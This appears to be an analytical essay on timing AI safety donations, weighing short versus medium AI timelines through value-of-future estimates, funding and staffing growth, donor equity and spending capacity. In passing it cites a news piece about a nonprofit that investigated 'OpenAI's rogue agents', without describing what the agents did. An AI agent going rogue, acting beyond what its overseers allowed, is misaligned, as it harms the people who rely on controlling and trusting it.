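Another Manifund post, *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), calculates a 53x return on early grants to Timaeus, a research group that was first funded in 2023, when it raised about $600,000. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, and the post credits Timaeus with a fifth of that. The 53x is therefore a ratio of later to earlier funding, and doesn't measure how much either sum reduced the risk from AI. The post also suggests that the grant might be the best of its year by this measure, so the figure is a poor guide to early grants in general.

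*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) calls the discount rate on spending extremely high but gives no number. Its reasons include the chance that AI will come soon, but also elections, the time it takes to train people and build credibility, and the advantage of setting the agenda first. *Time preferences for impact in the EA community* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) is even further from estimating how much more a dollar is worth if AI comes soon. It surveyed the effective altruism community about moral values, asking people to ignore tractability and say whether helping someone today matters more than helping someone equally in the far future.

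The two ratios interact for donors who own shares in AI companies. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that these shares will probably do best if timelines are short, in which case donors will wish they had spent more money sooner. If timelines are long, the shares will probably be a less impressive investment. A donor who waits for high returns is therefore most likely to get them when there is least time to use the money. One commenter stressed the benefit of learning more before giving. In an example with made-up numbers, the commenter valued a dollar given now to their favourite project as much as $1.70 given to the same project a year later, but only as much as $1.40 that they could give to anything a year later.

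Competition between donors should also make the value of money now and later differ by a smaller factor than R. One forum commenter argued that donors have a reason to even out the value of their grants over time, because if money did much more good in one year than in another, they could move some of it to the better year. But donors can't move money from a world where AI came late to one where it came early, except by buying assets in advance that pay off only if AI comes early.

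## A calculation that puts the value of money highest on medium timelines

Most estimates of R treat every averted AI takeover as equally valuable. In January 2026 Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill dropped that assumption in the Forethought research note on leverage. They estimated how good the future would be if humans kept control, depending on when AI arrives. By their figures, that future is worth most if AI systems can do all the work of AI research by the end of 2035, and less if that happens by the end of 2027 or 2045. They also argued that funders can't spend very large sums both quickly and well. They concluded that people who can work on AI takeover right away should plan for the shorter scenarios, while funders should plan for a date closer to 2035.

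### Risk and the value of the future

The calculation builds on Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), in which the expected value of the future is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of the future after that. For AI takeover, let P be the chance of avoiding it and V the value of the future without it. V runs from 0, which is as bad as a takeover, to 1, the best future anyone could achieve. A donor can then do good in two ways:

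good done = (rise in P) × V + P × (rise in V)

Taylor and MacAskill call the first part takeover impact and the second part trajectory impact. A grant for research on controlling AI systems mostly raises P, while one for preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI mostly raises V. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives the exact formula, which uses the value of V before the donor acts in the first part and the value of P afterward in the second.

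For work against takeover, the value ratio splits into two factors:

R = (cut in risk per dollar if AI comes early ÷ cut in risk per dollar if AI comes late) × (V early ÷ V late)

The crowding argument and the models of research success are about the first factor. Taylor and MacAskill put numbers only on the second.

### The four conditions for a near-best future

They assumed that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that a near-best future has to meet four conditions. Each author estimated the probability of meeting each condition, given that there is no takeover and the preceding conditions are met. V is the product of these four probabilities.

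| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
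| V as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| V recomputed from the rows above | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Both authors linked this risk to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one country could dominate all the others. Taylor put China's chance of getting one at 10% on 2027 timelines, 30% on 2035 timelines and 50% on 2045 timelines, and the chance that extreme concentration would follow at about 50%. The chance of the US getting one fell from 85% to 55% to 35%, and the chance of a coup there, if it did, from 22% to 10% to 7%. For 2027, the risk is therefore

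0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 24%

and the chance of avoiding it is 76%. MacAskill's inputs were different. The chance that any country gets such an advantage falls from 90% to 75% to 60%, and the chance that the US wins the race to AGI falls from 95% to 80% to 50%. These imply a Chinese advantage in 4.5%, 15% and 30% of cases, about half of Taylor's figures. MacAskill also put the risk of extreme concentration at 50% in China but only 10–20% in the US.

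The row for other catastrophes, mainly wars and engineered pandemics, hardly affects the result. If advanced AI comes later, governments have longer to build defences against biological weapons, but other people also have longer to make them. War could be less likely if AI advances either very suddenly or very slowly, because a sudden advance might leave a rival no time to start a war and a slow one would leave time for treaties.

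Good enough values are those that would develop into near-best values after careful reflection. Taylor worried that people would hastily lock in slightly wrong values if AI came early. Power could also still rest with only about 100 people, which Taylor and MacAskill both thought would make good values less likely. MacAskill's figures are far lower than Taylor's, partly because he gave some weight to a strict standard that only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet.

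The last row covers ways people with good values could still fail. They might settle their views too early, suppress important ideas, adopt ideas that corrupt their values, or be unable to reach deals with people who want something else. Taylor thought liberal democracy was more likely on medium timelines, and was most worried about AI changing people's values on long timelines. MacAskill was especially unsure of this row. Open societies may be better at finding good ideas, but if AI produces extremely persuasive bad ideas, state control over information might help.

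### Recomputing the products

Taylor and MacAskill used their rounded products to compare the value of the future on different timelines. By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much on 2035 timelines as on 2027 timelines, and 1.93 times as much as on 2045 timelines. MacAskill's figures are 1.54 and 1.58.

Taylor's four inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Rounding can't explain a gap that large. The detailed figures for China and the US give a 73% chance of avoiding extreme concentration in 2045, slightly below the 75% in the table, but using 73% only lowers the product to 0.152. With the inputs as published and no rounding along the way, the ratios are:

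| Comparison | Taylor, published | Taylor, recomputed | MacAskill, published | MacAskill, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V in 2035 ÷ V in 2027 | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| V in 2035 ÷ V in 2045 | 1.93 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| V in 2027 ÷ V in 2045 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The correction doesn't change how either author ranks the three dates. It narrows the range of their estimates of how much worse 2045 is than 2035, from 58–93% to 62–75%.

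Taylor and MacAskill reach similar totals for different reasons. Most of the drop after 2035 comes from the reflection row in Taylor's figures (55% to 40%) and from the values row in MacAskill's (19.5% to 13.7%). Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because they discussed the arguments and MacAskill credits one of his to Taylor.

Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of the future on short timelines. But in the table's concentration row, 2035 is only 5% better than 2027 by Taylor's estimates and 8% better by MacAskill's. The differences are larger in the values row (14% and 22%) and the reflection row (10% and 21%). Concentration matters more than the figures in its own row if rule by a group of 100 accounts for much of the difference in the values row.

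### A hurdle for short timelines

Using Taylor's figures, the ratio of 1.31 in favour of 2035 means that a donor should favour 2027 timelines only if a dollar cuts takeover risk by at least 31% more on them than on 2035 timelines. It doesn't mean that a dollar does 1.31 times as much good on 2035 timelines. Using MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 56%. The published thresholds are 29% and 54%. A project that would cut the risk by 1 percentage point on 2035 timelines would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.6 points on 2027 timelines to do as much good.

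Many estimates of R are well above these hurdles. The forum estimate of tenfold per decade, or 6.3 between 2027 and 2035, falls to 4.8 with Taylor's figures and 4.0 with MacAskill's. A ratio of 3, the median in Coefficient Giving's survey, would fall to 2.3 or 1.9 if it measured risk reduction between the same two dates. But a ratio of 1.4 would fall to 1.07 or 0.9, so the hurdle matters most to people who already think a dollar is worth nearly the same in both scenarios.

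Both authors value the future slightly or moderately more if advanced AI comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2045, so a dollar doesn't need to cut risk by more in the 2027 case to do as much good. On Taylor's figures, it could cut risk by up to 25% less and still do as much good.

### Why money and labour have different ratios

The advice to funders depends much more on a separate argument, to which Taylor and MacAskill attached no numbers. If AI research runs without humans by the end of 2027, they expect the AI safety community to be fairly rich, because many members own shares in AI companies. But they expect it to be unable to spend most of the money in time, because projects that can use tens of billions of dollars are hard to find when there is no time to start organisations or train researchers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* also describes a shortage of people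 to choose the grants.

An experienced researcher or policymaker doesn't need that preparation and can start today, while fewer people are working on the problem than there will be later. Taylor and MacAskill found it plausible that such people could exceed the 30–50% threshold.

With more time, funders can build organisations gradually, start very large projects and support new lines of research. They may also be able to hire AI systems. A funder who wants a thousand human researchers has to find, train and manage them, but once an AI system can do the job, the funder can run as many equally skilled copies as they can afford. In Forethought's podcast on saving for the intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Davidson also expect AI workers to remove the hiring bottleneck.

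Hiring AI workers requires a period when AI systems are about as capable as people and still under human control. Forethought expects that period to last longer if AI comes later, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories, and it will probably take over software, the fastest of these, first. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, progress will be slow both before and after AI research runs itself. An older argument from the forums is that a longer wait could instead make the final advance faster, because more computing power will be available when someone finds the missing idea. If that is right, funders in 2035 might have no more time to hire AI workers than funders in 2027.

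Suppose that a unit of work cuts risk by some multiple more on 2027 timelines than on 2035 timelines. A funder should still prefer 2035 if money is hard enough to spend in a hurry. The table gives the break-even point, which is how much work a dollar has to buy in the 2027 scenario, as a share of what it buys in the 2035 scenario, for the two to be equally good.

| Risk removed by a unit of work, 2027 relative to 2035 | Break-even with Taylor's V | Break-even with MacAskill's V |
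|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 87% | 104% |
| 3 times as much | 44% | 52% |
| 6.3 times as much | 21% | 25% |

If work is 3 times as effective in the early scenario, 2035 is the better target only when a dollar spent on the early scenario buys less than about half as much work. If work is 6.3 times as effective, the dollar has to buy less than a quarter as much. Taylor and MacAskill's advice to funders therefore depends on either modest crowding or a severe shortage of ways to spend money.

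How severe the shortage is for the next dollar depends on how much other people spend. Suppose the field can make good use of $3 billion by the end of 2027. One more dollar would still pay for good work if other donors were going to spend $2 billion by then, but it would achieve almost nothing if they were going to spend $10 billion. A foundation deciding where to put tens of billions could therefore be right to focus on 2035, while a donor with $100,000 and a good project that needs money could be right to fund it now.

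Greenblatt has argued that funders underinvest in recruiting and community-building, especially retreats, partly because of mistakes by Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Good Ventures. If so, a shortage of people isn't always a reason to hold on to money, since some of it could be spent on finding more people. But recruits would have to become useful quickly to matter on 2027 timelines, and by December 2026 only about a year of that scenario was left.

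Taylor and MacAskill also say that long timelines have the advantage of letting the community's resources keep growing, and they cite past growth of 10–25% a year. Such growth raises the community's total impact, but if returns are logarithmic, eight years of it would divide the value of an extra dollar by between 2.1 and 6.

The same applies to hiring AI workers. As Carol N points out, most donors who expect advanced AI soon already own AI investments, so many of them could afford to hire AI workers, and a dollar spent that way in 2035 could be a very small share of the total.

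### How firm the value of the future is

Taylor and MacAskill described the work as a rough note and said several of the inputs were guesses they couldn't fully explain. They had expected the future to be worth more the later AI arrived, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much China's chances would improve with time. They thought they could easily have found money most valuable on short timelines instead if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They considered the idea of including the value of the future more important than the numbers.

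Small changes in numbers that nobody can measure would change the order. If Taylor's 2027 figures were 5 to 7 percentage points higher (83% instead of 76% for concentration of power, 62% instead of 57% for values, and 55% instead of 50% for reflection), the future would be worth the same on 2027 and 2035 timelines.

The hurdle also depends on the assumption that only near-best futures have much value. If the other futures without a takeover are on average a tenth as good as a near-best one, Taylor's hurdle falls from 31% to 20% and MacAskill's from 56% to 16%. If they are half as good, the hurdles fall to 5% and 2%. MacAskill's falls faster because he thinks a near-best future is so unlikely that even a small value for the others soon outweighs it. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and live reasonably well can therefore almost ignore this factor.

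People who think survival is improbable have a different reason to doubt the table. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival Is Unlikely (I)* argues that they should expect the worlds where humanity survives to be strange. For example, attacks on data centres might have stopped AI development, or a group might have used AI to seize power. If a coup is one of the few ways humans keep control on 2027 timelines, a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power is much too high. The hurdle for short timelines would then be higher than either author puts it.

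Worlds that avoid takeover because of a particular donor also differ from worlds that avoid it in general. Forethought's earlier essay on better futures gives an example with two equally likely kinds of world. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible. A badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average value of the two futures is 10%. But if someone's work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, and the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9%.

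Taylor and MacAskill's estimates don't include this correction. It cancels out of R if it is equally large at both dates, but it could be larger for 2035, because by then some governments will have used the extra years to prepare and others won't have. The extra dollar would then matter mostly in the places that hadn't prepared. If the correction were 31–56% larger in 2035 than in 2027, it would remove the hurdle. Taylor did allow for an effect that favours short timelines. A society that gets through a sudden, dangerous transition has probably shown more competence than one that gets through a slower, easier one.

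### The assumption about China

One LessWrong reader asked why the US should be expected to lose its lead if AI takes longer, and thought such an important premise needed much more explanation. The note gives some reasons: Chinese companies have more time to catch up, China may learn to make advanced chips, and if a later intelligence explosion depends on building chip factories, China may be able to expand production faster. But neither author derived the probabilities from these reasons.

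The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* supports the direction of the assumption. It estimates that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expects little change through 2027. If the US enforces its export controls as weakly as before, China could be making significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement could delay that until the late 2030s. The essay concedes that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, partly because it has more energy. Ord (2026) adds in *Broad Timelines* that the controls may have backfired by 2035, by giving China 13 years of strong reasons to build its own chip industry.

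Current figures support either view. Futurism, citing a Stanford report, said the best US model led its Chinese rivals by only 2.7% on a public ranking in March 2026. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. The US lead in model quality looks small enough to change hands soon, but the spending gap suggests that it might last.

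The assumption also holds only if a future led by China would be worth less. *How Good Would a CCP-Dominated AI Future Be?* tentatively predicts that people under the Chinese Communist Party would have fairly high welfare. It also tentatively predicts that this future would miss most of the possible value, because the best futures may need new moral ideas and most such ideas have come from the West. Like the hurdle itself, this matters much less to someone who thinks a good ordinary future is nearly as valuable as the best one.

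If the reader's objection is right, the case for 2035 becomes stronger against 2027 but weaker against 2045. If China's chance of a decisive advantage stays at Taylor's 10% and the difference goes to the US, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration rises to 88% in 2035 and 90% in 2045. The hurdle for 2027 then rises from 31% to 43%, and the advantage of 2035 over 2045 shrinks from 75% to 60%. That advantage would disappear if the values and reflection figures for 2045 were also as high as those for 2035.

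### Money for improving the future

For trajectory impact, the value ratio has a different second factor:

R = (rise in V per dollar if AI comes early ÷ rise in V per dollar if AI comes late) × (P early ÷ P late)

Better institutions are worth little if AI takes over, so this work does more good when takeover is less likely. In a hypothetical case where the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% on short timelines and 90% on long ones, a dollar has to improve the future 50% more on short timelines to do equal good.

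Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely if AI comes later, because more people will have worked on the problem and a slower advance would give developers longer to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. The counterargument they found most convincing is that current methods may be unusually safe, because today's models learn from human writing and so understand human values well, while systems built with a later method might not.

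They couldn't tell whether a dollar would improve the future more if AI came early or late. Researchers have only recently begun to study AI-enabled coups in depth, and another decade could reveal much better projects. But the people who care about such problems have unusually close ties to the leading AI companies now, and could lose their influence if governments took over or development moved to China. The authors tentatively advised people who do this work to plan for dates around 2045. The 2025 essay suggested that AGI need only be three years away for work in the most neglected areas to look comparatively better.

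This could change a funder's overall ratio a lot. With the 2025 essay's illustrative figures, an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best possible, raising V by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising P by one point. A funder who accepted those figures, and thought a dollar would buy about as many points of either, would spend mostly on improving the future, where R may well be below 1. But the essay also says the case for this work would most probably fail on tractability. A funder who doubts that money can improve the far future has little reason to change grants for preventing takeover because of this half of the calculation.

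## What records of funding and staffing show

The crowding argument depends on a forecast of how fast safety effort will grow, and the first few years of that forecast can now be checked against staff counts and grant totals. By one count of people at AI safety organisations, about 300 worked full-time on technical research in 2022 and about 100 on governance, policy and advocacy. By September 2025, those numbers had risen to about 600 and 500. Total staff grew by 40% a year, slightly faster than the 35% implied by the 2022 forum estimate of a 20x neglectedness penalty per decade.

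### Growth in people

If returns are logarithmic and tractability is constant, AI arriving ten years sooner multiplies the value of a safety dollar by the same factor that the field would grow by in ten years at the observed rate.

| Staff counted | Period | Growth per year | Ratio per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, fitted trend | 2010–2025 | 21% | 6.7 |
| Technical | 2022–2025 | 26% | 10 |
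| Technical and governance | 2022–2025 | 40% | 29 |
| The same, without government bodies | 2022–2025 | 34% | 19 |

For comparison, the past growth of 10–25% a year that Forethought cites gives a ratio of 2.6 to 9.3 per decade.

The 29x figure is probably too high. About 290 of the governance staff in the 2025 count worked at organisations that already existed in 2022. Those organisations may have tripled in size, or the earlier count may have missed many of their staff. If there were really 200 governance staff in 2022 instead of 100, total growth was 30% a year, or 14x per decade. A straight line also fits the number of governance staff since 2010 fairly well, which would mean that the percentage growth rate falls every year.

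People inside the field disputed some of the entries. An employee of one research centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 counted. A researcher at another thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. Errors like these don't affect the estimated growth rate if they stay the same proportion of the total, but they do if the person counting gets better at finding organisations.

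The largest gap in the records is company staff. The 2025 count includes only 90 technical staff at AI companies, 40 of them at Anthropic. Anthropic now has 5,300 employees, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If even 5% of them work on safety, that is 265 people at one company. Government staff are easier to count. The British and American AI institutes and the European AI Office had a combined staff of about 135 in 2025, and none of them existed in 2022.

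The staff records support the direction of the crowding argument, and roughly its original growth rate, for three of the twenty years the argument covers. The records end just before the largest increase in funding.

### Growth in money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each of the main funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
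|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

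The total roughly triples in a year. Some of the money is counted twice, because funders also give through one another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. But the 2026 total would still be about $1.5 billion, or 2.6 times the 2025 figure, if the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million it was finalising in June, Longview and Macroscopic repeated their 2025 totals, and Astralis stopped at the $60 million it had raised by August.

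Nearly half of the increase comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Going from $168 million to $1 billion in two years is growth of 144% a year. At that rate, its annual grants would reach about $7.5 trillion after another decade, twelve times what all Americans gave to charity in 2025. The recent figures are therefore better evidence of a one-off jump than of a growth rate.

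Other funders' records show less growth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023 and expects to give $64 million in 2026, a growth rate of 25% a year, or 9.1x per decade. Nearly all of that growth came from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind most of Coefficient Giving's money, who joined Jaan Tallinn as a second donor this year. Tallinn's $34 million is about what the fund gave in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund shrank from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, before it closed.

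A jump in spending affects R even if spending then stops growing, because R depends on the total spent by the time AI arrives. Suppose donors had spent $2 billion on AI safety before 2026 (an invented figure), they spend $1.85 billion this year, and annual spending then grows at a constant rate.

| Growth after 2026 | Total by end of 2027 | Total by end of 2035 | Value ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|
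| None | $5.7 billion | $20.5 billion | 3.6 |
| 10% a year | $5.9 billion | $31 billion | 5.3 |
| 25% a year | $6.2 billion | $64 billion | 10 |
| 35% a year | $6.3 billion | $103 billion | 16 |

These ratios are higher than growth rates alone would give over eight years (2.1 at 10% a year and 6 at 25%) because donors' annual spending is now large relative to all their earlier spending. Eight more years at the current level would more than triple the total spent.

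Adding companies and governments could change R a good deal. If their relevant work was worth $8 billion before 2026 and $2 billion a year from then on, R would fall from 3.6 to 2.7 in the first row and from 16 to 7.1 in the last. If their spending instead grew faster than donors' spending, R would rise. Only scattered figures are available. For example, Nvidia has committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, or $50 million a year, which is less than 3% of what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. The listed figures also exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

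Grant totals show what funders promised, which can be much more than grantees have spent so far. For example, Coefficient Giving's $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three years, and its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two.

### Donors who get rich when AI does

Safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI companies, so they will probably have more to give if AI advances quickly. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, worried mainly that a crash would leave them with less. As far as he could tell, Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz started with his wife, Cari Tuna, still had shares in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Option prices implied about a 15% chance that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia would lose more than half their value within a year.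 If AI shares crashed, other investments would probably be falling too, and donors' capital might halve.

A commenter wanted donors to sell their AI shares. Todd replied that in the fast case, where something like transformative AI begins to arrive, AI companies might go from 5% of the stock market to more than half, and their shares would beat the market about tenfold. A donor who had sold would miss more than 90% of the possible returns. The commenter responded that in such a world the gains might come only months before a catastrophe, too late for donors to spend them.

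In 2024 these stakes were private and hard to sell. Anthropic has since gone public, and its October 2026 filing confirmed that each of its seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, bases that estimate on the last private share price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the same pledges were worth $112 billion at the price at which Anthropic sold its shares on 18 November. The value of the pledges had risen by 41% in less than a month, although no one had pledged more.

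Anthropic has also tied its giving to its own success. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, and the board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the board does so after the first such rise, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its stake would be worth 2.1 times as much. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion.

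Very little of this is definitely AI safety money. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. Anthropic mentions the labour market as an example of what its fund could address, and keeps its safety research inside the company. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, says that new AI wealth could produce about $40 billion a year for all causes if donors spend 10% of that wealth annually. He said they had basically no idea how much would come through Coefficient Giving.

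*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a scenario model to estimate how much money would reach AI safety, narrowly defined. It counts only money from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. In the model, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays about level until 2035. The result depends on assumptions about how much equity the donors sell, how quickly they give and which causes they choose. If the founders owned one more percentage point of Anthropic, annual funding would rise by $326 million, more than the $220 million that the model counts as the field's entire funding in 2025.

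The jump comes in 2028 because the shares are hard to sell before then. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the founders may have to hold some of theirs until November 2027. If AI systems could do all the work of AI research by the end of 2027, the founders would be extremely rich, but most of their money would arrive too late to help. Donors' wealth should therefore affect R only slightly in a 2027 scenario and much more in a 2029 or 2030 one.

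Expected wealth can still raise spending before it arrives. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding now partly to prepare organisations for a possible wave of new donors, so the 2026 grant totals already reflect some of the effect of Anthropic's success.

The OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, account for about 15% of the field's expected 2026 funding. If Meta counts as an AI company, Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz's other grants also move with AI stocks, which brings the total to about 70%. If AI stocks tripled in a fast world and these donors' giving tripled with them, the field's spending would be 1.3 times as large, or 2.4 times as large with Meta included. An R of 10 would fall to 7.7 or 4.1, respectively.

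A crash would also lower R if it left donors in the slow world with less money to give. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that budgets for auditing AI companies would then shrink just as the case for audits grew stronger. Todd expected a crash to come with longer timelines, which would partly make up for the lost money. He thought a 50% fall might make his own forecast a couple of years later.

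Some funders are more exposed than others. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all causes, more than double the year before, though some of those donors may also own AI shares.

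### How quickly money becomes work

Forethought expects that if advanced AI comes soon, AI safety will be short of people and projects, not money. Recent figures fit that so far. Grants in 2025 come to about $510,000 per person in the staff count. If staff numbers grow by another 40% in 2026, the grants expected that year will come to $1.2 million per person.

Funders can decide on grants quickly. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale this year, decides on its smallest ones in five days on average. Coefficient Giving took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main round on 22 April and published its recommendations five months later, on 30 September. That is about 40% of the time left before the end of 2027.

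The fast grants are also mostly small. By the start of November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. Spending $1 billion at that average would take about 140,000 grants. Coefficient Giving has avoided this problem by making very large grants. Its awards to Redwood, Epoch AI and Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million, make up about 30% of what it expects to commit this year.

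These figures don't measure the delay between a grant and a useful result. The nearest evidence is how fast grantees grow. BlueDot went from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 over the next year, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Both existed before the current surge in funding, whereas a new organisation also has to find its first staff and premises. BlueDot's grants for starting new organisations last 6 to 12 months. A project that started in mid-2027 might therefore produce little before 2028.

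Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time, and it expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Some useful projects therefore go unfunded even though the largest funder could afford them, which is a reason to think a small donor's dollar can still do good on a short timeline. In September, Coefficient Giving described itself as hiring aggressively, but in mid-October its careers page had no open roles.

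A small grant round gives a rough idea of how much money such projects could absorb. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new grant programme, received 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 were funded, at about $30,000 each on average. If all 33 were among the 91, funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million. A donor could probably have spent that much within weeks, but one with $1 billion would have run out of endorsed projects almost at once. Endorsement is also only a reviewer's opinion that a project deserved money, and the unfunded projects were presumably weaker on average.

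At the other extreme, Chuzeville assumes that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, about 13% of what donors would have available. The unspent money would build up to about $20 billion by 2032, and the field could not use the full annual amount until 2033. If that is right, most extra money before the early 2030s would be nearly worthless unless it helped the field grow.

The 2026 grant totals suggest that this limit is too low. The model allows usable spending to rise 4.2-fold between 2025 and 2028, and the funders on Manifund's list expect their grants to rise about 3.3-fold in the first year. Part of the difference is because they define AI safety more widely and some of their grants cover several years. Funders may also be giving out money faster than grantees can use it well, but grant totals would be the same whether or not they are.

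Buying AI labour could be the fastest way to spend large sums, because no one would first need to found an organisation or train a researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Giving the 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count the same budget would cost $360 million a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025. Spending on coding agents at OpenAI has also been rising fast, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If safety researchers' spending grew at the same rate, it would pass $1 billion a year within two more months.

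These figures show how much AI a researcher can use, but they are weak evidence of how much a safety researcher would gain from using it. OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't pay list prices, so its researchers may use them for work that a nonprofit wouldn't think worth the money. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, so people still have to check the results and deal with the failures. At some point, using more AI would only give a researcher more output to check.

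Even so, being able to spend money on AI labour makes it less plausible that money spent in a hurry is worth very little. An earlier example assumed that a dollar buys a third as much work if AI comes early, which reduced a ratio of 32 for work to 11 for money. If AI labour meant that a dollar bought two-thirds as much work instead, the ratio for money would be 21. This applies only to research that AI systems can do now. AI labour is less help to a policy organisation that needs people whom politicians already trust.

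### What funders' choices reveal

Funders' behavior is another place to look for R. The forum commenter who wanted donors to even out the value of their grants over time argued that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, should move money to 2025 if its last dollar of AI safety spending would do more good then than in 2029. On this view, an outsider who expects money to do much more good now than later is implying that the funder has planned badly.

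Another commenter replied that the funder had too few grantmakers to spend more money well in 2025, so donors who could find good grants themselves might do more good by giving immediately than by waiting for the funder to expand. The first commenter answered that hiring is also a spending decision, so the funder should already have hired until another grantmaker was worth no more than another grant. But hiring takes time, so even a funder that planned perfectly for the timelines it expected can have too few staff when its forecasts shorten.

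Coefficient Giving's spending doesn't look like that of a funder that had equalised the value of its last dollar across years. If returns to each year's spending are logarithmic and opportunities are equally good, a sixfold increase in spending between 2024 and 2026 means that its last dollar in 2024 did six times as much good as its last dollar in 2026. Better opportunities could explain part of the increase. Coefficient Giving also cites news, including faster AI progress and forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner.

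Even perfect equalisation across years would not directly reveal R. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of coming early, in which case money saved for the 2030s is useless. By the formula used for Ord's book, and ignoring investment returns, a donor should move money from the 2030s to the present until a saved dollar does 1.4 times as much good in the late world as a dollar spent now if R is 1, 2.3 times as much if R is 3 and 5.3 times as much if R is 10. A donor could equalise perfectly at any of these values. A donor who puts R at 10 spends more now and leaves less for later, but an outsider can't infer R from the spending without also knowing the donor's forecast and how quickly returns diminish. The sixfold increase could even fit an unchanged R. If a funder's estimate of the chance of early AI rose from 10% to 40%, the odds of early against late arrival, and therefore the relative weight of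 the early world, would rise sixfold.

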